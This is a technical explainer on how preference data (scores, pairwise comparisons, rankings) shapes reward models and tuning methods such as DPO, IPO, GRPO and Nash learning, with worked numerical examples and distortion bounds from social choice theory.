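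A coarse scale may explain part of this. Suppose an assertive tone adds 0.2 points to a judge's impression of a response, but the judge reports only whole numbers. The tone then changes the score only about one time in five, but it can decide every comparison between otherwise equal responses. The same scale would miss four out of five real improvements of that size, so scores work best when the differences in quality are large.

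Fageot and colleagues, however, reviewed the debate in February 2026 and report that most published findings favour comparisons over scores. They cite only one earlier paper that argues the opposite. One possible reason is that the two formats have different weaknesses. In a comparison, the same rater judges both responses, so any tendency to be strict or lenient cancels out. This helps a lot with a pool of human raters but little with a single AI judge, which applies one standard throughout and may be more easily distracted by style.

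An experiment without human raters is consistent with this explanation. Metz and colleagues used the known true reward in ten control tasks, such as walking and driving, to simulate comparisons and ratings from 1 to 10, then trained agents on each type of feedback. Ratings were competitive with comparisons, and noise degraded both. The simulated ratings came from one source and divided the range of rewards into equal steps, so they had no offsets between raters and no uneven use of the scale. Metz and colleagues did not test language models, and they say the results still need checking for language model alignment.

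## What pairwise comparisons and rankings record

Comparing two responses avoids the distortion that arises when some raters score more strictly than others, but it does not record how good either response is or how much better one is than the other. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of the difference by assuming that people choose less consistently between responses of similar quality, but it does not estimate how good either response is in absolute terms.

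### Rewards without a zero point

Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for the warm reply, the list of tips and the blunt reply predict the same choices as rewards of 102, 101 and 100, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them. Zhu and colleagues therefore require the reward parameters to add up to zero. Even then, the comparisons determine the rewards only if they connect all the responses. If annotators compare A with B and C with D but never compare a response from one pair with a response from the other, adding 5 points to both C and D doesn't change the predictions for either pair.

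Preference data normally pair responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to one prompt doesn't change which response the model predicts people will prefer. A reward model may give a response to one prompt a 3 and a response to another prompt a 2, but the labels give no direct evidence that the first response is better.

For the same reason, a comparison can't show that the winner is acceptable. This matters most when the winning responses are worse than what the policy already writes and tuning makes them more likely. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model whose responses usually deserve 9 out of 10, tuned on pairs in which the winner deserves an 8 and the loser a 6.

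Suppose this model gives a 9-point response with probability 0.6, the winner with 0.3 and the loser with 0.1, so its average quality is 8.4. DPO increases the odds of the winner over the loser, which start at 3 to 1. Tuning could double those odds by moving probability from the loser to the winner, which would raise the average to about 8.5. It could also double them by moving probability from the 9-point response to the winner, which would lower the average to 8.1. DPO's loss on the pair is the same in both cases.

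Something like this could easily happen with UltraFeedback, a widely used set of AI-judged responses. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues report that about 80 per cent of its winning responses came from models that Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, ranks below Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model they were tuning. The share of winners that were worse than Llama's own responses is probably lower, because a weaker model sometimes writes the better answer and the winners had already beaten other responses.

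D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' remedy, anchored preference optimisation, specifies whether the probability of each response should rise or fall. One version raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's. Another, for models that are already better than the winners, lowers both but lowers the loser's more. The pairs don't contain the information a developer needs to choose between the versions. The researchers also built new pairs by having GPT-4-turbo make small improvements to Llama's own responses, so that the winner would usually be better than the original. With 32,000 of these pairs and an anchored loss, Llama's score on the MixEval-Hard benchmark rose by 7.65 per cent, which closed 45 per cent of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. They attribute most of the gain to the pairs, not the loss.

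### Distance inferred from disagreement

The Bradley–Terry formula can also be inverted: if a share p of people prefer one response, the implied gap in reward is log[p/(1 − p)]/κ. With κ = 1, agreement of 62 per cent implies a gap of 0.5, and 88 per cent implies a gap of 2. A single label doesn't show the size of the gap, so the reward model has to infer it from many labels on the same or similar pairs.

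This inference assumes that people agree more when the difference in quality is larger, but people also agree about trivial differences. If two replies differ only by one spelling mistake and 99 per cent of people prefer the correct one, the implied gap is 4.6. If 62 per cent prefer a warm reply to a frank one, the implied gap is only 0.5, even if people on both sides care a great deal. With λ = 1, the ideal tuned policy multiplies the odds of the correctly spelled reply by 99 and those of the warm reply by 1.6.

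Comparisons also do not determine the scale of the rewards, because they reveal only κ multiplied by the reward gap. If annotators are twice as sensitive to quality as the developer assumes, every fitted gap will be twice as large as it should be. This has the same effect on the tuned policy as halving λ, so the developer can correct it by doubling λ. If κ varies between people or prompts, no single λ can correct the error.

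### When every label agrees

If every label favours A over B, a larger gap always fits the labels slightly better. A gap of 5 predicts that 99.3 per cent of people will choose A, and a gap of 10 predicts 99.995 per cent. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) shows that the policy that minimises DPO's loss then gives B zero probability, however large λ is, so the KL penalty no longer affects the choice between A and B.

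This can happen even when people disagree. If 80 per cent of people prefer A, three labels will all favour A about half the time. Many datasets have only one label per pair, so every pair in them looks unanimous. A real policy seldom reaches zero, because similar pairs with opposite labels counteract each other and developers stop training early.

A separate reward model provides another safeguard. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues observe that reward models underfit unanimous labels in practice, partly because developers regularise them. If the reward model scores A only 3 points above B, tuning with λ = 1 multiplies the odds of A over B by about 20 instead of removing B. DPO lacks this safeguard because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

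*Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) also finds that λ can't limit the gap when preferences are deterministic. It adds that DPO learns too little from pairs on which people split almost evenly. This objection is weaker, because an even split gives little reason to favour either response.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues propose identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the unbounded reward with the probability that a response beats a randomly drawn one. This probability can't exceed 1, so unanimous labels no longer imply an infinite reward. For a single pair, *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives the loss, which in the notation used here is:

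loss = (λh − ½)², where h = log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)]

Here y_w is the winner and y_l the loser. The ½ is easiest to understand with only two responses, A and B, that are equally common. If everyone prefers A, it beats a randomly drawn response three-quarters of the time, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. B does so one-quarter of the time, so the difference is ½. The table shows how much each method would multiply the odds of A over B in this case, with λ = 1.

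| People who prefer A | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 62% | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 4 | 1.3 |
| 99% | 99 | 1.6 |
| 100% | no limit | 1.6 |

The two columns use different reward scales, so IPO isn't necessarily more cautious just because its numbers are smaller. With λ = 0.1, IPO would multiply the odds by 148 for unanimous labels, but this factor is finite and the developer can control it through λ. In exchange, IPO responds much less to the difference between 80 and 99 per cent agreement.

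Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrate IPO's advantage on small artificial problems. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) compared DPO and IPO on a language model tuned with HH-RLHF, and both substantially lowered its accuracy on one commonsense and two mathematics benchmarks. The paper's own method, which adds a separate penalty for moving away from the reference policy, maintained accuracy. IPO prevents one kind of overfitting by limiting the gap, but its loss applies only to responses in the preference pairs, so it does nothing directly to preserve the policy's answers to mathematics problems.

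Margin methods instead specify how far apart the two responses should be. Song describes SLiC-HF, whose loss stops pushing the responses apart once the winner leads by a fixed margin, and MMPO, which replaces the certainty implied by the label with a softer target. If the target gives the winner an 88 per cent chance of being better, the best-fitting gap is 2, even though the recorded label favours only one side.

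The reward models for Llama 2 Chat and UltraRM are trained with a margin m that reflects how strongly the annotator or AI judge preferred the winner. According to Jiang and colleagues, the loss becomes −log σ(r_w − r_l − m), leaving out a scaling constant. If the winner leads by 1 point, the loss is 0.31 with no margin and 1.31 with a margin of 2, so training pushes the scores of strongly preferred responses further above those of the losers. The margin doesn't cap the gap, because the loss keeps falling toward zero as the gap grows.

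A margin adds information about people only if it is based on a measurement of how strong their preference is. SLiC-HF's fixed margin limits overfitting but treats slight and strong preferences alike. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a method that adjusts λ for each pair, with a stronger penalty when the gap is large. That method calculates the gap from the policy's own probabilities, so it also adds no information about how strongly people prefer one response to the other.

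The strength of a preference can also take more data to estimate than its direction. In *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, Li (2026) calculates that 738 independent pairs are enough to estimate how often a model ranks responses in the recorded order, to within 5 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. At the same confidence level, 738 pairs are also enough to estimate the average margin to within 0.1 if margins span 2 points, but about 74,000 are needed if they span 20 points.

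### Strong preferences and cycles

A reward model can predict the result of a comparison that nobody has made by using how each response compares with a third. Suppose A beats C 99 per cent of the time and B beats C 98 per cent of the time. The Bradley–Terry model then predicts that A beats B 67 per cent of the time.

*Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses the same numbers to show that this prediction is very sensitive to small errors. If a model learns that A beats C 98.01 per cent of the time instead of 99, it predicts an even contest between A and B. If it learns 99.99 per cent, it predicts that A beats B 99.5 per cent of the time. (The paper prints 96 per cent for this last figure, but its formula gives 99.5.) A difference of about 2 percentage points on one pair therefore shifts the prediction for another by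 almost 50.

In 100 comparisons between A and C, C would win about twice under one model and almost never under the other, so a few stray labels could decide which model the data support. Comparing good responses only with obviously bad ones is therefore a poor way to find out which good response is best. A hundred direct comparisons between A and B would easily show whether the two are evenly matched or A wins 99.5 per cent of the time.

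A group's preferences can also form a cycle, even when each person's are consistent. Suppose a third of people rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C and two-thirds C to A. No single reward can match all three majorities, because it would have to be higher for A than for B, for B than for C and for C than for A. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when all three rewards are equal, and it predicts an even split on every pair. Optimising this reward favours none of the replies, even though a clear majority has a preference on each pair.

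IPO doesn't assume that a single reward explains everyone's choices, but its result depends on how common each response is in the data. If B makes up 60 per cent of the responses and A and C 20 per cent each, A beats a randomly drawn response 57 per cent of the time, B 50 per cent and C 43 per cent. IPO then favours A because A usually beats B, the most common response.

Jiang and colleagues describe Nash learning from human feedback, which treats tuning as a game between the policy and a mixture of the policy and the reference model. Without the pull towards the reference model, the solution to this cycle is to give each of the three replies a third of the time, since no other policy would win more than half of its comparisons against it. This treats the three majorities equally, but each user still gets a reply that two-thirds of people would swap for another.

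### Rankings as repeated choices

Annotators can also put several responses in order. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to this case. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on learning rewards for control tasks, describes it as choosing the best response, then the best of those that remain, and so on. For K responses, the probability of a ranking is:

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K) = product over k of exp(r_k) / [exp(r_k) + exp(r_{k+1}) + … + exp(r_K)]

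The symbol ≻ means "ranks above", and r_k is the reward of the response in place k. If the warm reply has a reward of 2, the tips 1 and the blunt reply 0, the warm reply ranks first with probability e²/(e² + e + 1), or 0.67. The tips then rank second with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. Multiplying these gives a probability of 0.49 for the correct order. The reverse order has a probability of 0.02.

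With only two responses, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. Like Bradley–Terry, the formula depends only on differences in reward, so ranking first doesn't mean that a response is good. Xu and Kankanhalli find that the formula is also sensitive to small changes when some preferences are very strong.

### How much a ranking can convey

A judgement with n possible outcomes can convey at most log₂ n bits of information.

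| Judgement | Possible outcomes | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| One comparison | 2 | 1 bit |
| One ten-point score | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| One order of four responses | 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Four ten-point scores | 10,000 | 13.3 bits |

So one ten-point score can convey more than three times as much information as one comparison, and scoring four responses can convey almost three times as much as ordering them. But evaluators rarely use the whole scale. If a judge gives 80 per cent of responses an 8, 10 per cent a 7 and 10 per cent a 9, each score conveys at most 0.92 bits. Comparisons also convey less than their maximum. Suppose two responses are equally likely to be the better one, and the evaluator picks the better one 73 per cent of the time. A single label then conveys only about 0.16 bits about which response is better.

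Jiang and colleagues say that rankings convey more than pairs and are about as easy to collect. That is probably true only of short lists. Zhu and colleagues cite psychological research on the limit on how many items people can compare at once, including a recommendation of no more than seven, while InstructGPT's annotators ranked up to nine.

A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, which could convey 6 bits if an annotator judged each pair separately. The ranking conveys at most 4.6 bits because some pairs follow from others. If A ranks above B and B above C, A must rank above C. Only 24 of the 64 possible combinations of six judgements form a consistent order. Errors are also linked, so an annotator who mistakenly ranks the best response last gets three of the six pairs wrong.

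*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) proves that, under the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking of K responses yields K/2 independent comparisons (rounded down if K is odd). For a ranking of four, these could be A against B and C against D. The paper uses this result to get several judgements of the same two items from one ranking, by including multiple copies of each in the list. It acknowledges that the benefit may be an artefact of the model, since a person is unlikely to rank each copy independently.

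### Fitting whole rankings or splitting them

InstructGPT's developers split each ranking into all its pairs and trained the reward model as if annotators had judged those pairs separately. Zhu and colleagues compare this with fitting the Plackett–Luce formula to the whole ranking. They prove that the estimates from both methods approach the true reward as the number of rankings grows, if the model is correct and the data cover the relevant responses. Fitting the whole ranking gives estimates that vary less in large samples.

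The proof doesn't give a simple number for this advantage, but the advantage is easy to calculate when all the responses are equally good. The table shows how many separately judged pairs, drawn at random from the same responses, would give the same precision as one ranking.

| | Ranking of four | Ranking of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs it contains | 6 | 36 |
| Value when fitted whole | 3.8 pairs | 12.3 pairs |
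| Value when split into pairs | 3.6 pairs | 10.8 pairs |

Splitting a ranking into pairs wastes about 6 per cent of a ranking of four and 12 per cent of a ranking of nine. Counting the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as independent evidence would be a more serious mistake, because it would make the reward model seem to rest on more than three times as much data as it does.

For small samples, Zhu and colleagues' upper bound on the error is lower when rankings are split into pairs, because the bound for whole rankings grows with the length of the list. They attribute this to a loose proof. Their comparison assumes that people rank as the Plackett–Luce model describes. If annotators choose the best response carefully but order the rest carelessly, neither method is guaranteed to find the true reward.

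Other methods train the policy on whole lists without a separate reward model. Song describes PRO, which compares the best response with all the others, then the second best with those below it, and so on, much like the Plackett–Luce formula. RRHF uses a simpler loss that penalises the policy when its probabilities put the responses in a different order from the ranking.

LiPO gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the list, and PPA directly optimises NDCG, a standard measure of ranking quality that does the same. The usual NDCG formula weights each response by 1/log₂(rank + 1), so swapping the first and second responses lowers NDCG about five times as much as swapping the third and fourth, if the differences in quality are equal. This weighting suits applications where only the best response matters. However, calculating NDCG requires a quality score for each response, which a ranking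 alone doesn't provide.

Song argues that pairs and lists retain more of the "multi-dimensional structure" of preferences than scalar rewards do, and so makes "Preserve Preference Structure" a design principle. This holds if annotators rank each quality separately, but a single overall ranking combines helpfulness and safety just as an overall score does. The practical argument for rankings is that people may rank responses more reliably than they score them.

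### Scores that become relative within a group

GRPO subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation, so the training signal loses both the level and the spread of the scores.

| Scores | GRPO's advantages | Without the division |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 |
| 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | −0.015, −0.005, 0.005, 0.015 |

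GRPO can give identical advantages to a group of four responses that range from poor to good and a group of four that are almost equal in quality. It preserves the relative spacing of the scores within each group as well as their order. For example, scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9 would give advantages of −0.93, −0.56, −0.19 and 1.67.

Dr. GRPO, a variant that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* introduced in 2025, drops the division by the standard deviation. The second group's update is then 20 times smaller than the first group's. Dr. GRPO still subtracts the average, so the best of four bad responses still gets a positive advantage.

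Dr. GRPO also changes how a response's length affects the update. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) points out that GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens but only −0.001 if it has 1,000, so long mistakes get a smaller penalty per token. The paper argues that this may partly explain why responses grew longer during the training of DeepSeek's R1-Zero. Dr. GRPO instead divides every response's contribution by the same constant.

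When answers are either right or wrong, the standard deviation depends only on the share that are right. It is 0.5 when half are right and about 0.1 when 1 per cent are. In large groups, dividing by it multiplies the harder question's weight relative to the easier one by five. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) shows that without the division, the expected update follows the average success rate. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) relates both methods to a third, DAPO, which discards groups whose standard deviation is zero.

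Whether developers should keep the division depends on what the spread of scores means. If an AI judge gives essays scores between 7 and 8 but uses the whole scale for code, the division puts the scores for both kinds of prompt on a similar scale. But if the essays are almost equally good, the division amplifies noise.

Removing the division made little difference in one recent test. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a model with 1 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics for 80 steps. Two runs with Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 52.9 and 54.4 per cent, compared with 52.6 per cent for a single standard run. The advantage is no larger than the variation between runs. Mathematics questions have checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't cover a noisy judge whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point. Removing the division would change the update most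 in that case.

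## What an ordering cannot determine, even with unlimited data

Even if annotators never made a mistake, compared every pair of responses and supplied unlimited labels, tuning on those labels could still produce a poor policy. One policy has to serve many prompts and many people, and orderings don't show how much is gained or lost on each prompt or by each person.

### A good answer that never comes first

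In this example, a model has three ways of answering, A, B and C, and can't tell three prompts apart, so it must answer all of them the same way. The table gives the utility of each way of answering. The last row gives each one's Borda count, a voting score that awards 2 points for first place on a prompt, 1 for second and 0 for last.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
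| Prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda count | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A wins the count, although C has a much higher total. Zhao and colleagues use an example of this form and call C a "compromise candidate", because it is not the best answer to any prompt but does well on all of them.

A different voting rule would not solve the problem and, as with the spelling checker, neither would extra labels. If C were worth 0.1 on every prompt instead of 0.9, every ordering would stay the same, but A would be the right choice. A policy that uses C 23 per cent of the time and A otherwise gets 80 per cent of the best possible total in both cases, and no policy can guarantee more.

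The loss arises only because the model treats the three prompts alike. A model that could distinguish prompt 3 from the others could use B there and A elsewhere, for a total of 3, and the orderings would be enough to train it this way.

### Why reward learning acts like a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that standard reward learning ranks responses as the Borda count does. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the underlying identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof. They define a response's Borda score as the chance that it beats a response drawn at random from those that annotators compare. They then assume unlimited comparisons and let the Bradley–Terry model give every response its own reward. When the loss is at its minimum, its slope with respect to each reward is zero,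 which means that for every response y:

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side rises with r(y), so the response with the higher Borda score must have the higher reward.

In the example, the fitted rewards are 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B. They predict that A beats C 61 per cent of the time and beats B 72 per cent of the time. Both true figures are 67 per cent, so each prediction is wrong even though their average is correct. If developers keep weakening the KL penalty, the tuned policy ends up using A for everything.

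Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring compromises over divisive options. This seems to contradict Zhao and colleagues, but both descriptions can be right. If 51 per cent of people rank the options A, C, B and 49 per cent rank them C, B, A, then C beats a random rival about 75 per cent of the time and A only 51 per cent. The Borda count therefore picks C, although a majority prefers A. In the example with three prompts, C always comes second, so it beats a random rival exactly half the time, however close it comes to winning.

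A real reward model can do worse than the Borda count, because it uses the same parameters to score every response. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and colleagues showing that a reward model that is linear in a fixed set of features can score one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. This happens when other comparisons have more influence on the shared parameters. The Borda score also depends on which responses annotators see, so adding near-copies of one answer can change the rewards of the others.

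### The loss over many prompts

Zhao and colleagues extend the example to any pretrained model. As in the account of tuning described earlier, the model has a fixed set of m circuits, or abilities. They treat each prompt as a voter and each ability as a candidate, and prove that for any model and any tuning algorithm, there are utilities for which the best assignment of prompts to abilities is better than the tuned one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. This holds even if the labels are noise-free and unlimited, and the algorithm can request new ones during training.

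The proof uses a construction from voting theory. Suppose, for example, that the model has 100 abilities and faces ten equally large groups of prompts that it can't tell apart. A different ability ranks first in each group. Any policy must use at least one of these ten abilities no more than 10 per cent of the time. Suppose that this ability is worth 1 on prompts in the group where it ranks first, and all other abilities are worth nothing there. On every other prompt, each ability is worth 0.01, apart from tiny differences that determine the order. Always using the neglected ability would give an average value of 0.109, while the policy gives at most 0.019, which is 5.7 times less. The group with so much at stake can't be identified from the orderings.

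This is a worst-case result, and developers can't easily turn it into a prediction. Nobody knows how many abilities a real model has, and the theorem leaves out the constant that multiplies √m. It also assumes far more prompts than the model can distinguish, which is plausible, although language models do distinguish many kinds of prompt. The loss is large only if people's utilities differ sharply between prompts that the model treats alike. The theorem shows that such utilities exist for every model, but not that people have them.

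### Backtracking as a compromise

Zhao and colleagues argue that some reasoning habits resemble C. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model stops, questions an earlier step and tries again. This can correct a wrong answer to a hard problem, but on an easy one it only makes the response longer. In the DeepSeek R1 responses they examined, the vast majority of the backtracking served no purpose. They conclude that the model had learned to backtrack as a general habit because it couldn't tell when backtracking was necessary.

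To find out how annotators would react to backtracking, they generated many answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions. For each question, they picked two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to choose as an annotator would. It chose the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases, both when given InstructGPT's labelling instructions and when simply asked to pick the better response.

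A preference for direct answers over backtracking could steer tuning towards the approach that solves fewer problems. Suppose both approaches solve 80 per cent of problems, backtracking alone solves another 10 per cent, and neither solves the rest. Annotators choose the direct answer when both are right, the right answer when only one is, and either at random when both are wrong. The direct approach then wins 85 per cent of comparisons. Zhao and colleagues suggest telling annotators to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. In this example, backtracking would then win 10 per cent of comparisons and lose none. They add that this works only on tasks where a coarse idea of success is enough.

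The experiment is weak evidence that comparisons suppress reasoning in practice. Both answers were correct by design, so the test left out problems where backtracking helps. Zhao and colleagues used one AI model in place of human annotators and didn't train a policy on the labels. Readers may well be right to prefer a short correct answer. Developers could also avoid this bias by showing annotators only the final answers.

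### Reading strength from noise

Noisy labels can reveal more than perfect ones. Suppose annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model with κ = 5. On prompts 1 and 2, they now choose A over C only 62 per cent of the time, because the two are almost equally good. On prompt 3, they choose C over A 99 per cent of the time. Averaged over the three prompts, C beats A 58 per cent of the time and B 79 per cent, so standard reward learning picks C, the right answer. It keeps picking C until κ reaches about 14, when annotators choose a response worth 1 over one worth 0.9 about 80 per cent of the time. If annotators are more consistent than that, it goes back to picking A.

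Some earlier theoretical work was optimistic about preference data for this reason, but Zhao and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on the noise. It would have to reflect the strength of preferences consistently, which they think is unlikely for reasoning. Developers would also have to know in advance how noise relates to strength.

Even knowing how the chance of choosing a response depends on its utility may not be enough to recover the utilities. In another version of the Bradley–Terry model, that chance is proportional to the utility. A response worth 0.9 then beats one worth 0.3 three-quarters of the time, but so does a response worth 0.09 against one worth 0.03. The labels determine the ratio of the utilities but not how much the choice matters on a given prompt. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst-case loss can then grow in proportion to m, faster than the √m they found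 for noiseless labels, because the earlier theorem also required the utilities on each prompt to add up to 1.

### People who want different things

The same problem arises when people disagree about a single prompt. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study a population in which each person has their own utilities, between 0 and 1, and chooses according to the usual Bradley–Terry model. They measure a method's distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case. If each person provides only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than

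(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

when there are many possible responses, however many people take part. At κ = 5 this comes to about 2.5.

To see where the figure comes from, suppose that 20 per cent of people value one reply at 1 and all others at 0. The other 80 per cent value that reply at 0 and every other reply at 0.1. With κ = 5, the special reply wins almost exactly half of its comparisons, because the minority almost always choose it while the majority reject it only somewhat more often than not. The other replies also win half of their comparisons with each other. The labels are therefore effectively random and can't help an algorithm find the special reply, even though its average utility is 0.2, compared with 0.08 for the others.

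The sigmoid curve in the Bradley–Terry formula causes this loss. It is steepest where two responses are equally good and flattens as the gap widens. At κ = 5, an advantage of 0.1 raises the chance that someone chooses the better response from 50% to 62%. An advantage of 1, ten times as large, raises it to 99%, which is only about four times the increase. Weak preferences therefore count for more, relative to their size, than strong ones. The lower bound is the curve's slope at zero divided by its average slope up to an advantage of 1.

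| κ | Chance of choosing a 1 over a 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper bound for RLHF without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

Consistent annotators make this problem worse, as they did in the example with three prompts. At κ = 1, where votes are noisier, the curve is nearly straight over the whole range, so the share of votes is a good guide to average utility. Collecting enough noisy votes takes longer, but Gölz and colleagues' result concerns the uncertainty that remains with unlimited votes.

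Nash learning, which treats tuning as a game between policies, achieves the lowest possible distortion. The proof uses two straight lines to bound the sigmoid curve. If U(π) is the average utility of policy π, then for any two policies:

win rate of π against π′ − ½ ≤ κ · [L · U(π) − ℓ · U(π′)]

Here L is ¼, the slope of the sigmoid at zero, and ℓ is (σ(κ) − ½)/κ, its average slope from 0 to κ. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy that the KL limit allows, including the best policy, meaning the one with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is therefore at least zero when π is the Nash policy and π′ is the best policy, so the best policy's average utility is at most L/ℓ times the Nash policy's. L/ℓ is the expression in the lower bound.

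The evaluator's labels therefore cause a loss that no algorithm can guarantee to avoid, but the choice of algorithm determines how much larger the loss can become. Without a KL limit, RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least about κ for large κ, roughly double that of Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues' upper bound on RLHF's distortion is the square of the lowest possible distortion. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis because they assume both find the exact optimum.

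### When the comparisons don't match the reference policy

With a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with κ. In an example from Gölz and colleagues with three replies, 97.5 per cent of people value A at 0.2, B at 0 and C at 1, while the other 2.5 per cent value B at 1 and both A and C at 0. Almost every comparison in the data is between C and either A or B. At κ = 5, A beats C 3.0 per cent of the time and B beats C 3.1 per cent, so the reward model scores B slightly higher than A.

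This would do no harm if the policy could give C, which has the highest reward and average utility. But suppose the reference policy gives A and B about half the time each and almost never gives C. A KL limit of 0.69 nats then keeps C rare but lets the policy move entirely from A to B. RLHF makes this move, although A has an average utility of 0.195 and B only 0.025. The loss is a factor of about 8, or about 600 in the same construction at κ = 10. Nash learning directly compares the policies that the KL limit allows with each other, so its bound stays the same.

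Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, show that this exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the responses in the comparison data and those from the reference policy. They still assume that people disagree and follow the Bradley–Terry model, but they limit the mismatch, which Gölz and colleagues allow to be any size. They set a limit B on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the data and its probability under the reference policy. They also clip the rewards to a fixed range. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion of RLHF then grows in proportion to κB, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. If C makes up 99.8 per cent of the responses in the comparison data but 0.1 per cent of those from the reference policy, B is at least 6.9.

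When the comparisons come from the reference policy, the distortion is of order κ, as it is for Nash learning. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) had also suggested that a better match would help the Borda count. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

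The title calls RLHF "a decent utilitarian aligner", and the result supports that description for developers who collect comparisons on their own model's responses. A loss of about 2.5 at κ = 5 is still unavoidable, and a distortion "of order κ" may be several times larger. The exponential case results largely from poor coverage, which developers can improve by choosing different pairs to label.

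### Asking for a little more

The loss is unavoidable when each person answers only one question. One comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent between two replies from one that is evenly split between people with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues review several results showing that a second comparison from each person is enough to tell such populations apart if people's preferences have a suitable structure. They also mention response times, since a quick decision may indicate a strong preference.

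Asking each person for more comparisons helps only if the algorithm tracks who made them. RLHF and Nash learning pool everyone's comparisons, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the lower bound still applies to both when each person makes two or more.

Developers can also ask for some scores. In the example with three prompts, a single score for C on each prompt would show whether it was worth 0.9 or 0.1. Zhao and colleagues cite a theorem by Amanatidis and colleagues that the loss can be kept within a constant factor, however large m is, by asking each voter for a number of scores proportional to log² m. In Zhao and colleagues' model, each prompt is a voter. As m rises from 100 to 10,000, log² m quadruples, while √m, which governs the loss without scores, rises tenfold.

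So few scores are enough because the ordering is already known. To find where utility drops below half that of the best ability, a developer can ask about the ability in the middle of the ranking, then use the answer to decide which half to search next, and repeat. With 100 abilities, this takes about seven questions. Repeating the search for a series of lower thresholds gives an approximate utility for every ability, and the number of thresholds also grows with log m.

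The theorem assumes correct scores. Real scores have the offsets and ceilings described earlier, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that collecting scores that are a good guide to utility is an open problem. Even so, the theorem suggests that developers who rely on comparisons would gain more from a few well-calibrated scores than from another large batch of comparisons.

### Following the majority

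Another approach keeps one comparison per person but assumes that people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, so for every person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) prove that, under this assumption, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility.

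Standard reward learning can get the order wrong even under this assumption. Suppose half of people value reply A at 3.2 and half at −0.8, while everyone values B at 1 and C at 0. A has the highest average value, 1.2. With κ = 1, A beats B 52 per cent of the time and C 64 per cent, and B beats C 73 per cent. But B has the higher Borda score, because it beats a randomly chosen rival 60.5 per cent of the time and A only 57.8 per cent. Aouad and colleagues attribute this to weighting, and show that for one common type of data, standard reward learning gives people less weight the more certain they are of their choices.

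The sign estimator replaces the usual loss with a count of the labels that the reward model contradicts. The result then depends on which option the majority prefers, not on the size of the majority, so the reward model ranks A first.

Aouad and colleagues tested the method on "digital twins", simulated people calibrated to real ones, without requiring their preferences to be symmetric. The learned reward disagreed with the population's average preference on 8 per cent of comparisons, compared with 12 per cent for standard reward learning. The angle between the learned and true directions of preference fell from 63 to 41 degrees, which is still a large error. The proven rate of learning is also slow. For linear rewards, cutting the error tenfold takes about 1,000 times as much data, compared with the usual 100 times in statistics.

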